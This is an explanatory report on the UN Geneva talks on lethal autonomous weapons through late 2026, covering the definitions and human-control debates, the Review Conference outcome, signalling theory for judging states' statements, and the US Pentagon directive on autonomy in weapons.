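# What states say in the UN talks on autonomous weapons and what they build

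## How the UN talks on autonomous weapons work

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. UN documents call such weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS. Governments have discussed limits on them in Geneva since 2014 under a United Nations treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but the talks have not yet produced a binding rule. During the same years, many of the participating governments have funded, bought or used weapons with growing autonomy. Comparing their statements with their weapons programs requires some knowledge of the talks, because the procedures and definitions used there limit how far any statement can commit a government.

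### The convention and the consensus rule

The CCW opened for signature in 1981. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe it as a framework treaty that applies two general rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, to specific weapons. The rules forbid indiscriminate attacks and weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. The actual restrictions are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives that remain after the fighting. Each protocol binds only the parties that accept it. A treaty on autonomous weapons from this forum would probably be a sixth protocol, and governments that disliked it could decline to join.

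Such a government can also block the protocol itself, because the consensus rule lets any of the 128 parties stop a decision, whether to open negotiations or to conclude them. Any deal was therefore likely to rest on a low common denominator, the Associated Press wrote in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites the Guardian's observation that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. (The 2003 protocol on explosive remnants deals mainly with clearance.) Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in the 2000s ended up writing separate treaties outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

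Because the talks work by consensus, a single state can block a treaty. When one state is certain to refuse, others can call for a treaty with little risk of having to live under it, and any with private doubts can stay quiet and let a blunter delegation block it.

### From expert meetings to a rolling text

The subject reached the Geneva talks through the UN's human rights bodies. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, urged governments to adopt national moratoriums on lethal autonomous robots. Later that year the CCW parties, at the suggestion of Brazil and France, agreed to convene a meeting of experts on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". The mandates have used that phrase since. It is broad enough for all the parties to hold talks under it without committing to an outcome.

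Informal expert meetings ran from 2014 to 2016. In December 2016, the Fifth Review Conference of the CCW created the Group of Governmental Experts, which UN documents call the GGE on LAWS. Despite its name, the group is a meeting of government delegations. All parties to the CCW can take part, and other states, international organizations and campaign groups can attend as observers.

In 2019 the group of experts adopted 11 guiding principles. In them, the group affirmed that international humanitarian law applies to all weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that the interaction between human and machine should ensure lawful use. Some states wanted a treaty to follow, some a political declaration, and others only a clarification of existing law. Blanchard and Goussac record no consensus on that choice, and it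 is still the main division. Because all three camps accepted the principles, a state's support for them doesn't reveal much about which camp it belonged to.

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets autonomous weapons engage and the duration and scope of their operations, and that they must not deploy a system that cannot comply with international law. In November 2023 the CCW parties gave the group a three-year mandate to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the nature of that instrument. The mandate called for less than a draft treaty and left open the possibility that no treaty would follow.

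Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group for those three years. He described its method at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, recorded in the United Nations' machine-generated transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group met formally for 30 days, ten each year. From the second session of 2024 it worked on a "rolling text", which he drafted and revised after each round. The text had five parts: a characterization of the weapons, the application of international humanitarian law, prohibitions and regulations, further measures such as testing and legal review, and responsibility and accountability.

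The group adopted its final report by consensus, formally on 4 September 2026. The chair announced that afternoon that the meeting would "stop the clock", and Human Rights Watch says it actually ended in the early hours of 5 September. In the last days, delegations removed or softened several provisions, and Austria said the outcome remained well below its expectations.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

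States spent much of the final week on paragraph 25, which sets out what the rest of the text applies to. It is based on wording in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, which describes a LAWS as one or more weapons combined with other technology into a working system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

Before the adoption, the chair read into the record how the group understood the revised paragraph. Three points in the United Nations transcript of that meeting matter for reading national statements. First, the test is what a weapon "is capable of", words that apply to everything that follows them in the paragraph. The purpose or primary function of a design is irrelevant, and the group considered but did not adopt proposals to define the weapons by purpose. Second, a weapon is not excluded from the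 characterization just because a human defined a category of targets for it, if the system itself then decides which objects in that category to attack. Third, the characterization excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out have themselves determined the specific target or "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation they have identified.

A loitering munition shows how this works. It is a drone that circles an area in search of a target and destroys it by crashing into it. Suppose the airframe, camera and warhead stay the same. In the first version, a soldier steers the drone by video link until impact. The drone cannot find a target on its own, so it is outside the characterization. Then the manufacturer installs software that recognizes armoured vehicles, and the crew launches the drone with orders to attack any such vehicle within a given area. The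 drone is now inside the characterization, because the crew chose a category and the machine chooses the object. If the crew instead marks one particular tank on the screen, and the same drone follows that tank and hits it after jamming has cut the link, the exclusion appears to cover the attack. A drone that carries the software while its crew steers by hand is harder to classify, because its capability suggests that it is inside the characterization and the crew's own choice of target suggests that it is outside. The chair asked delegations to read the two sentences together and consistently, which does not obviously settle the matter.

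In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the opening of that final session, Ireland called the exclusion a loophole and credited Brazil and Pakistan with raising the concern. It argued that the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels, the less reliable the operator's original assessment of the target becomes. Brazil proposed an addition about the time and circumstances of the attack. Germany, which preferred a broad characterization to a narrow one, thought this might address other delegations' concern about excluding fire-and-forget weapons. Bangladesh wanted to replace "a specific group of targets" with "a group of specific targets", because the existing wording might let a machine pick individual targets from a group that a human had only outlined. The chair kept the existing wording and addressed the objection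 in his recorded understanding.

States also disagreed over the word "lethal". South Korea proposed adding a reference to lethal force to the opening sentence, but Panama, Ireland and others preferred to keep the compromise wording. Under the December text, a system still counts as a LAWS if it only injures people or damages objects.

A software update or a change of mode can change whether a weapon counts as a LAWS without any change that an outsider could see. A government can therefore truthfully say it has no LAWS while it holds hardware that a single update would turn into one.

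### Two tiers and the human role

Most states that want new rules favour a two-tier approach. The first tier covers types and uses of autonomous weapons that would be unlawful in all circumstances. The second sets limits and requirements for all the others. Blanchard and Goussac point out that this structure is common in arms control and suits both documents that describe existing law and documents that create new law. A state's support for two tiers is therefore little guide to its position unless one also knows what it would put in the first.

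The first tier of the December 2025 rolling text forbids using LAWS that are of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or otherwise cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law. It also forbids using those whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. International humanitarian law already forbids most or all of this. A government could accept the first tier and keep every weapon it owns, as long as it maintained that each has some lawful use. In 2024, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a prohibition that also refers to weapons functioning "without human control or oversight", which the rolling text addresses in its second tier.

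The second tier has more practical content. It would have states limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system can carry out autonomously. A system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a human. Operators should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to disable itself. These measures would restrict how long the loitering munition may circle and over what ground. However, the text mostly uses "should" for these measures, and delegations disputed that wording. In the United Nations transcript for 3 September 2026, the chair says he dropped one paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which they thought sounded like a treaty, and "should" risked weakening existing obligations.

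States disagree about the human role in both tiers. The December text required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Roughly, judgment is a person's assessment that an attack is lawful and sensible, which can be complete before launch. Control suggests that a person also limits what the weapon does afterwards and can stop it. If a commander studies an area, concludes that only enemy armour is there and sends a munition to hunt it for half an hour, the commander has exercised judgment. Whether the commander still has control depends on the limits in the software and whether the munition can be recalled.

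Some delegations object that "control" is not a term of existing humanitarian law. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, an account of the March session from a group that campaigns for a treaty, reports that the United States refused "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the UN group to put "human" before both "control" and "judgment". When the chair presented the final report, he used the phrase "control and human judgment", which grammatically allows for control by something other than a person. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Given these different readings, a minister who promises to keep humans in control could mean that a soldier approves each strike or that a staff officer approves a search area.

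### Counting the supporters

From 2025 a growing group of states declared that the rolling text was good enough to start negotiations. The group initially numbered 42. Brazil delivered the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) on behalf of 39 parties, including itself, and three observer states associated themselves with it. The 42 included long-standing advocates of a treaty, such as Austria and Mexico, as well as France, Germany and Pakistan. The United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, India, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine were not among them.

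Varella reports that the number of supporting states rose from over 40 to over 70 during the March 2026 session, after a group of African states and others joined. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign coalition, counted 66 CCW parties among the supporters in August. By the end of the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states, of which 70 were parties. Those 70 make up about 55 per cent of the membership, which would be enough to win a vote if the forum held votes. The Guardian's November figure of more than 100 states is higher because it counts general support for a new law, which is a looser test.

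These totals come from organizations that want a treaty, though the 2025 statement names every state behind it, so anyone can check. More importantly, the states said only that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of a text. They did not accept any particular prohibition, and some still disagreed about whether the result should be legally binding.

Votes in the General Assembly in New York are a second measure of states' positions. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, decides by majority, so no state can veto a resolution, but its resolutions are not binding. Austria has led a resolution on autonomous weapons each year since 2023. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) gives the committee's vote on 6 November 2025 as 156 in favour and 5 against, with 8 abstentions. In the committee's October 2026 vote, 163 states were in favour.

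The 2025 resolution won one of these large majorities but demanded little. The committee called on the CCW parties to work towards completing the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation". The resolution did not open negotiations, and it encouraged further exchanges in New York without scheduling any. Stop Killer Robots itself called the approach modest. Two months earlier, only 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate. The comparison is imperfect because the General Assembly includes states that never joined the CCW, but most governments that voted yes had not said they were ready. Because the text was so mild, a no vote or an abstention arguably reveals more about a state's position than a yes vote does.

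### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 to consider the group's report. Guterres had set that year as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (within one year, according to the Guardian), but the proposal failed. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), drawing on reports by Politico and NPR, describes how Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, kept out observers including the European Union, and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegations continued talking informally. The United States suggested five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats, who were on the other side of the argument, told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and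 Israel had also resisted binding rules behind closed doors.

Before dawn on 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law. The group of experts is to report back in 2028, which leaves 2027 and part of 2028 for drafting. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. According to a Brazilian diplomat, the states that wanted firm rules softened their position in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

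On paper this goes further than the 2023 mandate, which was to formulate elements of an instrument. The task now is to elaborate the instrument itself. The General Assembly used the same verb when it set up a committee to "elaborate" what became the 2024 cybercrime convention. That committee was told to produce a convention, however, whereas an "instrument" could turn out to be a political declaration or a list of good practices. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

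The parties have agreed to keep meeting and to work on a text. The reported terms do not require them to finish it, join it afterwards, or pause a program in the meantime, and each can still object at every stage. Both supporters and opponents of a treaty could therefore agree to this mandate while giving up almost nothing.

### Evidence of what states build

The statements can be compared with program evidence, meaning budgets, contracts, doctrine, tests, exports, recovered hardware and battlefield reports. None of this evidence was produced to show whether a machine or a person picks the target, which is the question paragraph 25 raises, and each kind can mislead in a different way.

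Budgets are good evidence of priorities and scale, because money a government spends on one thing can't be spent on another. They are weaker evidence of what a system does, because autonomy is often one feature of a larger program and has no budget line of its own. Money for research may also never lead to a weapon. Comparisons between countries are biased too, since a government that publishes detailed defence budgets will look busier than one that classifies them, even if the second is building more. Contracts are more specific, since they name a supplier, a product, a quantity and often a date. But the public version may leave out the targeting functions, and an announced order doesn't show that anything was delivered.

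Published doctrine is useful evidence of what commanders must do before they use a weapon, and a binding internal directive has some force that a speech in Geneva lacks. But doctrine is still close to a public statement, because states write it knowing that foreigners will read it, and units in combat may not follow it.

Tests and exports show that a system has been built, but claims about what it can do need careful interpretation. A manufacturer wants buyers to believe that its drone can find targets alone, while the ministry that owns the same drone may want diplomats to believe that a human is always involved. A demonstration against a parked vehicle on a clear range also proves little about performance under jamming. Exports allow people outside the producing state to examine the hardware, and they sometimes disclose what they find.

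Recovered hardware is the hardest evidence to fake in bulk. Engineers who take apart a crashed drone can identify the camera, the processor and any memory, and judge whether the drone could run recognition software on board. The chair's reading of paragraph 25 depends on that capability, but the hardware rarely shows that the software chose the target in a given attack. The side that collected the wreckage also decides what to publish.

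Battlefield reports bear most directly on whether weapons are choosing targets themselves, but they are the least reliable evidence. Video of a strike looks much the same whether a pilot or a program made the final choice, and people on the ground cannot tell which it was. The Associated Press cites activists who say that armed drones able to strike independently have been used in select instances but not rolled out widely, and Stanciuc cites campaigners who say such weapons have been tested or used in Ukraine and Gaza. Armies and manufacturers have reasons to exaggerate or deny the same events. A single report of an autonomous attack should carry little weight unless evidence with a different bias supports it, such as a contract that specifies the targeting function or wreckage with a processor able to run it.

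## Cheap talk, costly signals and hedging

Budgets, contracts and wreckage give outsiders a rough idea of what a government is building. Whether its speeches in Geneva add anything depends on what it would gain by misleading its listeners. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly with simple models in which a speaker knows something the listener doesn't, and the listener has to decide what to do after hearing the speaker.

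### What cheap talk can convey

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make without giving anything up, that binds no one and that outsiders cannot check. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such statements can still be informative, because listeners act on them and a misled listener may do something that hurts the speaker too. They imagine a worker, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer with one demanding job and one easy job. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she tells the truth and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she claims high ability in either case and the employer learns nothing.

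Governments in Geneva usually fall somewhere between these two cases. Many would like to seem more willing to accept limits than they are, and they gain from exaggerating a little. But if a government exaggerates wildly, other delegations may draft a treaty around its words, and it would then have to refuse in public what it had seemed to offer.

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that a speaker in this position can credibly report only which of a few ranges the truth lies in, not the exact truth.

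Suppose a state's true willingness to accept limits on autonomous weapons is a number from 0 (it would accept none) to 1 (it would accept a complete ban). Only the state knows its number, and before it speaks, other delegations consider every value equally likely. After it speaks, they estimate the number. They want their estimate to be accurate, but the state wants it to be 0.05 above the true value. Both sides know the size of this gap, which is the state's bias, b. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual estimate and the one it would prefer.

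Exact claims are not credible under these conditions. A state at 0.40 would say 0.45 if listeners took numbers at face value. If they learned to subtract 0.05, it would say 0.50. Farrell and Rabin point out that discounting never solves the problem, because the speaker can always add the discount back.

Now suppose that listeners recognize only three messages, "low", "medium" and "high", and respond to "medium" with an estimate of 0.30 and to "high" with 0.733. The state at 0.40 would still like an estimate of 0.45, but it can no longer exaggerate slightly. It truthfully says "medium", because 0.30 is closer to 0.45 than 0.733 is.

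A state exactly on the border between two ranges must be indifferent between the two messages, or states just beside it would switch. Listeners who know only the range will estimate its midpoint. If the range below the border has length L and the range above it has length M, the two midpoints average to the border plus (M − L)/4. The state is indifferent when that average equals the border plus b, so M = L + 4b. Each range is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b, or 0.2 in this example. Three ranges of length x, x + 0.2 and x + 0.4 fill the scale when x is 0.133. A fourth would not fit, because the increments alone would add up to 1.2.

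At most three messages are then believable, covering 0 to 0.133, 0.133 to 0.467, and 0.467 to 1. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) restates the general condition that j messages are possible only if b is less than 1/(2j(j − 1)). So b must be below 1/4 for two messages, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four. The table shows the most informative set of messages for several sizes of bias.

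| Bias b | Believable ranges | Listeners' estimate for each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0–0.133, 0.133–0.467, 0.467–1 | 0.067, 0.30, 0.733 |
| 0.10 | 0–0.30, 0.30–1 | 0.15, 0.65 |
| 0.20 | 0–0.10, 0.10–1 | 0.05, 0.55 |
| 0.25 or more | 0–1 | 0.50 |

The highest message is always the vaguest. With a bias of 0.05, "high" covers more than half the scale, from states that would accept a near-total ban to states that would accept rather less than half of one, while "low" covers only 13 per cent. With a bias of 0.20, a "high" message raises the listeners' estimate only from 0.50 to 0.55, while a "low" one cuts it to 0.05. According to a 2025 lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, the top range has to be wide so that a state just below it would have to exaggerate too much for it to be worthwhile. At a bias of 0.25 or more, no message carries any information.

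In the weapons talks, a government's claims of great restraint are its least informative statements, and admissions that it is unwilling to accept restraint are more informative. Such an admission damages the government's standing, so it has little reason to make one that isn't true. A refusal can also provoke reactions abroad. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) models a crisis in which a threatened state has more options than backing down or standing firm, and an adversary's cheap talk can change beliefs about the adversary's intentions. A government that expects its neighbours to arm or seek new allies has a reason not to sound hostile unless it means it.

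In the model, listeners know the speaker's bias, but in Geneva they have to guess it and may even get its direction wrong. A government that sells drones or hopes to deter a neighbour may want to look less restrained than it is. A government in a negotiation may pretend to be reluctant so that it can win concessions. Refusing to accept limits serves such a government's interests, so listeners should be as sceptical of its refusal as they would otherwise be of a promise.

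In another solution to the model, which theorists call babbling, listeners ignore everything and speakers therefore say anything. Farrell and Rabin think this implausible among people who share a language, because listeners normally start from the usual meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker wants them to believe it. Delegations that disagree about what "human control" means have less shared language to start from.

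### Tying hands and sinking costs

A costly signal is a statement or act that a state with other intentions would find too costly to imitate. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders tie their hands when they create a cost that they will face only if they fail to follow through, typically punishment by voters or legislators. They sink costs when they spend money at the outset that they cannot recover, whatever happens next.

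In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of missiles launched from Earth against satellites. This is an example of tying hands. Keeping the pledge requires almost nothing from day to day, but breaking it would leave a cloud of debris that other countries could track, so critics at home and abroad would know at once. The destruction of almost 2,700 American and Soviet missiles under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty looks more like sinking costs. Neither government could recover what it had spent on the missiles, and one that expected to need them soon would have been reluctant to destroy them.

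Few real signals only sink costs or only tie hands. The missile treaty also tied hands, because it came with inspections. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, makes the same point about mobilizing an army, which costs money regardless of the outcome and also improves the odds in a war. This affects how far a signal can be trusted. In Fearon's model leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, though he acknowledged that this does not seem to hold in every real case. Slantchev showed that bluffing becomes possible when a single act both sinks costs and ties hands.

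*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds installment and reducible costs to sunk and tied-hands costs. Installment costs, such as the upkeep of nuclear weapons at a base abroad, fall due later whether or not anyone challenges the state. A state pays reducible costs upfront but can offset them if it keeps its word. In Quek's experiments, sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. A foreign ministry with intelligence reports may judge differently from the participants, but the results suggest that the prospect of mild embarrassment adds little to a government's credibility.

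CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It counts unilateral policy statements and votes in multilateral bodies as ways of tying hands. That seems generous for the weapons talks. A vote for a resolution ties a government's hands only if some later act would clearly contradict the resolution, and many of the texts in Geneva and New York are worded too loosely for a clear contradiction.

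Even a precise pledge fails if the gain from breaking it exceeds the penalty. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure rivals about advanced AI, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary when the country benefited. They add that a penalty that deters a state today may seem trivial after a large shift in power, and that intentions change when new people take office. Weapons pledges have both weaknesses. A promise not to let software choose targets is easy to keep while the software performs badly. If the software improves or a war starts, the gain from breaking the promise grows, but the penalty may not grow with it.

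### Hedges and false pledges

Hedging means keeping two courses open. A government might back a future ban on autonomous weapons while developing the weapons the ban would cover, reasoning that it will stop if its rivals do but will need the weapons otherwise. This is not necessarily dishonest, because a government can sincerely support a ban and still have good reason to prepare for either outcome if it is unsure whether others will join.

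A false pledge is different, because the government claims to accept a restraint now while secretly violating it. The Soviet biological weapons program is the clearest example. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. It was also one of three governments chosen to hold the treaty's official documents. Within about two years Soviet leaders had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian biotechnology organization that provided cover for a greatly expanded weapons program. The program as a whole came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned much more from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin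 acknowledged the program in 1992.

The Soviet Union could have hedged by saying that it favoured a ban but would continue its work until inspections were in place. It could also have joined and kept only the defensive research that the convention allows, which would have preserved some expertise for a later reversal. Either way, other governments would have had a roughly accurate picture of the risk.

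It is harder to tell a hedge from cheap talk. "We will join a ban if every major military power does" is a real offer if the government thinks the others might agree. If it is confident that one of them will refuse, it can say the same thing without expecting to have to join. Its conduct provides some evidence of whether it is keeping the option of a ban open. A government that is doing so might press the reluctant powers to join, delay fielding the weapon, or design it so that crews can remove the autonomous mode. One that does none of these things is probably not hedging, whatever conditions it attaches to its support for a ban.

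### What states would have done anyway

Even sincere, specific and well-kept promises can mislead, because states choose which promises to make. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, responded to research finding that states generally comply with their treaties, with little need for enforcement. They accepted the finding but disputed its implications, arguing that states often comply because they have written treaties that require little of them. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, and a shallow treaty can have an excellent record of compliance.

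Suppose 60 states sign a treaty and 57 of them comply, a rate of 95 per cent. If 55 of the 57 would have behaved the same way without the treaty, it changed the conduct of only two. American compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, is weak evidence that the treaty changed US policy, because President Richard Nixon had renounced the country's biological weapons in 1969, more than two years before the convention opened for signature.

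von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested the problem on a commitment in the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty not to restrict certain foreign payments. Beth Simmons had earlier found that governments which accepted this commitment tended to honour it. Von Stein used a statistical model that allows for unobserved reasons to sign, and concluded that the commitment itself had little power beyond the conditions that led governments to accept it. In their reply, Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, criticized that model's assumptions and argued that a treaty can screen states and constrain them at the same time. The statistical dispute concerns a monetary rule with a long record of data. Nobody can run a comparable test on a treaty about autonomous weapons that does not yet exist.

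Even if a treaty mainly attracts governments that were already willing to follow its rule, outsiders can still use its list of members to identify them. But the list is poor evidence of what those governments would do if following the rule began to harm their interests. A country with no autonomous weapons, no plans to buy any and no hostile neighbour can sincerely support a ban and give up nothing. Its support becomes more informative if its circumstances change and it keeps its position.

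### Why outsiders find it hard to check

Promises are easiest to believe when others can verify them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts cheap talk with an older line of models, in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie about it. In those models, listeners can infer bad news from silence, because a speaker with good news would prove it. By that logic, a government with no autonomous weapons should invite inspectors, and a refusal should be treated as evidence that it has them.

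Arms control seldom works that neatly, because governments also keep secrets for reasons unrelated to cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe a trade-off between transparency and security. An agreement needs enough monitoring to catch violations, but the same monitoring can show a rival where a state's forces are and how to defeat them. If one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely allow, they won't reach a deal, even when both would prefer mutual restraint to an arms race.

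Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the argument to technology with both civilian and military uses in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They ask how easily an inspector can distinguish military uses from civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the wider economy. Inspectors need more access to detect cheating when the uses look alike, and more access exposes more secrets when the technology is deeply embedded. Agreement is hardest when both problems are present.

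Autonomous weapons appear to have both. The cameras and processors in a target-seeking drone are similar to those in phones and cars, and the drone may differ from a remotely piloted one only in its software. An inspector would need to examine that software, and perhaps the training data and mission logs. An adversary who had seen these could learn which decoys deceive the drone and when it fails. Even a full inspection would cover only the software installed that day. A government that refuses access may have something to hide, or it may just want its weapons to keep working, so others can infer less from its silence than they could in the disclosure models.

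Published directives, cancelled contracts and export records still allow a partial check. They can reveal a large gap between a state's promises and its weapons programs, though they cannot prove who chose a target.

### How unenforced words might constrain

In the theories so far, public statements constrain states mainly through penalties, inspections and interests. Many scholars of international law think a public position can also change what officials regard as normal. Lawyers cite it when they review a weapon, and a minister who wants to depart from it has to explain why. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, describes how realism, which explains state behaviour mainly through power and interest, pushed the study of compliance aside for decades after the Second World War, before rival approaches revived the idea that law and institutions matter.

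Embarrassment can have a similar effect. Frank Schimmelfennig's *The Community Trap* (2001) argues that some members of the European Union had material reasons to oppose admitting eastern European countries, but gave way because supporters of enlargement kept reminding them of their own declarations about a united, democratic Europe. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, which was not legally binding, is another common example. The Soviet Union signed it and accepted its language on human rights, which gave critics a text they could hold their own government to. Soviet dissidents then formed a group to document violations. The authorities jailed many of them, so the constraint was weak at first, and historians disagree about how much the agreement contributed to later change.

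People may also be more honest than the models assume. Farrell and Rabin cite an experiment in which bargainers who could talk did better than should be possible in theory, and they infer that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie. This may not carry over to diplomats, who speak on instructions and may not know what their defence ministries are building.

A government's statements can embarrass it only if others can see that its actions contradict them. The Soviet Union's signature on the Biological Weapons Convention did little to restrain Biopreparat while the program stayed secret, but after defectors exposed the program, the signature gave the United States and Britain grounds to demand answers. Vague wording also protects a government, even when its weapons are public, because it can say that they fit its definition of human control. Statements about autonomous weapons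 are therefore most likely to constrain a government when their terms are clear and its weapons program is at least partly public.

### Four questions for reading a statement

Four questions follow from these arguments. The answers in the table describe clear cases, and real statements will often give mixed results.

| Question | Cheap talk | Hedge | Costly signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the statement rule out once its terms are defined? | Nothing, or only what existing law forbids | Something definite, but later or on a condition | Something definite, now |
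| Does that include anything the state has or is buying? | No | Yes, and the work continues in the meantime | Yes, and the state stops or changes the work |
| What would breaking or reversing it cost? | Almost nothing | Little, until the condition comes true | More than the state would gain, or it has already paid |
| Can outsiders check? | No | They can see the program and the condition | Yes, well enough to expose a serious breach |

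Suppose a government is buying a loitering munition that can choose its own targets. If it tells the group of experts that humans must always be responsible for the use of force, it has ruled nothing out, because it can say that the officer who orders the launch is responsible. If it says it will retire the munition once a treaty with its main rivals takes effect, but keeps buying in the meantime, it is hedging. If it cancels the contract, publishes the cancellation and passes a law against buying a replacement, it has already accepted a loss and would face another if it reversed course.

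The order of the questions matters because a government cannot break a promise that excludes nothing, so high penalties or good inspections add nothing to it. But clear terms are not enough. The Soviet pledge of 1972 was definite and covered weapons the country had, and the government would have been embarrassed if caught breaking it. Only the last question would have given a reader reason not to rely on the pledge.

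A government that opposes any new treaty has ruled out nothing for itself, so its refusal would count as cheap talk under the first question. But the refusal may be among the most informative things the government says, if it loses goodwill by refusing and has no obvious reason to exaggerate its reluctance. The refusal can also be entirely consistent with the weapons the government builds.

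## The United States

The United States opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons and is spending heavily on increasingly autonomous drones. It has published detailed rules for autonomous weapons in Pentagon Directive 3000.09, and its delegates in Geneva take most of their language about human judgment from that directive.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The central rule of the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the original directive in November 2012, and one of his successors, Kathleen Hicks, approved the revised version in January 2023. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", but it sets conditions. A weapon must work as expected in realistic tests against an enemy trying to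 defeat it. It must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get new instructions. Operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

None of this requires a person to approve each target or watch the weapon after launch. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article on a West Point blog about the law of war, says that under the standard, operators can intervene in the system and override it. The directive's text is weaker, because it treats weapons with a human supervisor who can stop an attack as only one type of autonomous weapon and allows others.

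The directive also distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. The chair of the UN group made almost the same distinction when he explained paragraph 25, so Washington's disagreement with supporters of a treaty is not mainly about which weapons are autonomous. One important difference is that the chair said a design's purpose was irrelevant, while the directive relies partly on intention. A drone does not need the special review if the Pentagon does not intend any of its modes to work autonomously, even if its software would allow it.

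Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The officials check the testing plans, the legal review, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and whether the design leaves room for human judgment. Exempt weapons include supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by shooting at incoming missiles or other objects, and non-lethal systems, such as jammers, that affect only equipment. Formal development starts after a preliminary design review, so an office can experiment with a prototype before the first approval, but it needs the second before putting that prototype into operational use. The deputy secretary can waive both approvals in an urgent case.

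No exemption in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons covers a weapon that targets people, so such a weapon would need the directive's review. But the directive doesn't forbid it or any other type of weapon. According to Lawfare, many people inside and outside the Pentagon believe the directive bans certain weapons, when it only determines which ones get extra scrutiny. Human Rights Watch (2023) said the revised version did not adequately address the ethical, legal and security risks. The directive also excludes mines, cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon. It therefore doesn't cover software that recommends targets to a human staff, however much the staff rely on the recommendations.

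On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for reliable, controllable AI and for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how a rushed revision would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He worried that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident so that the host government would expel the American forces.

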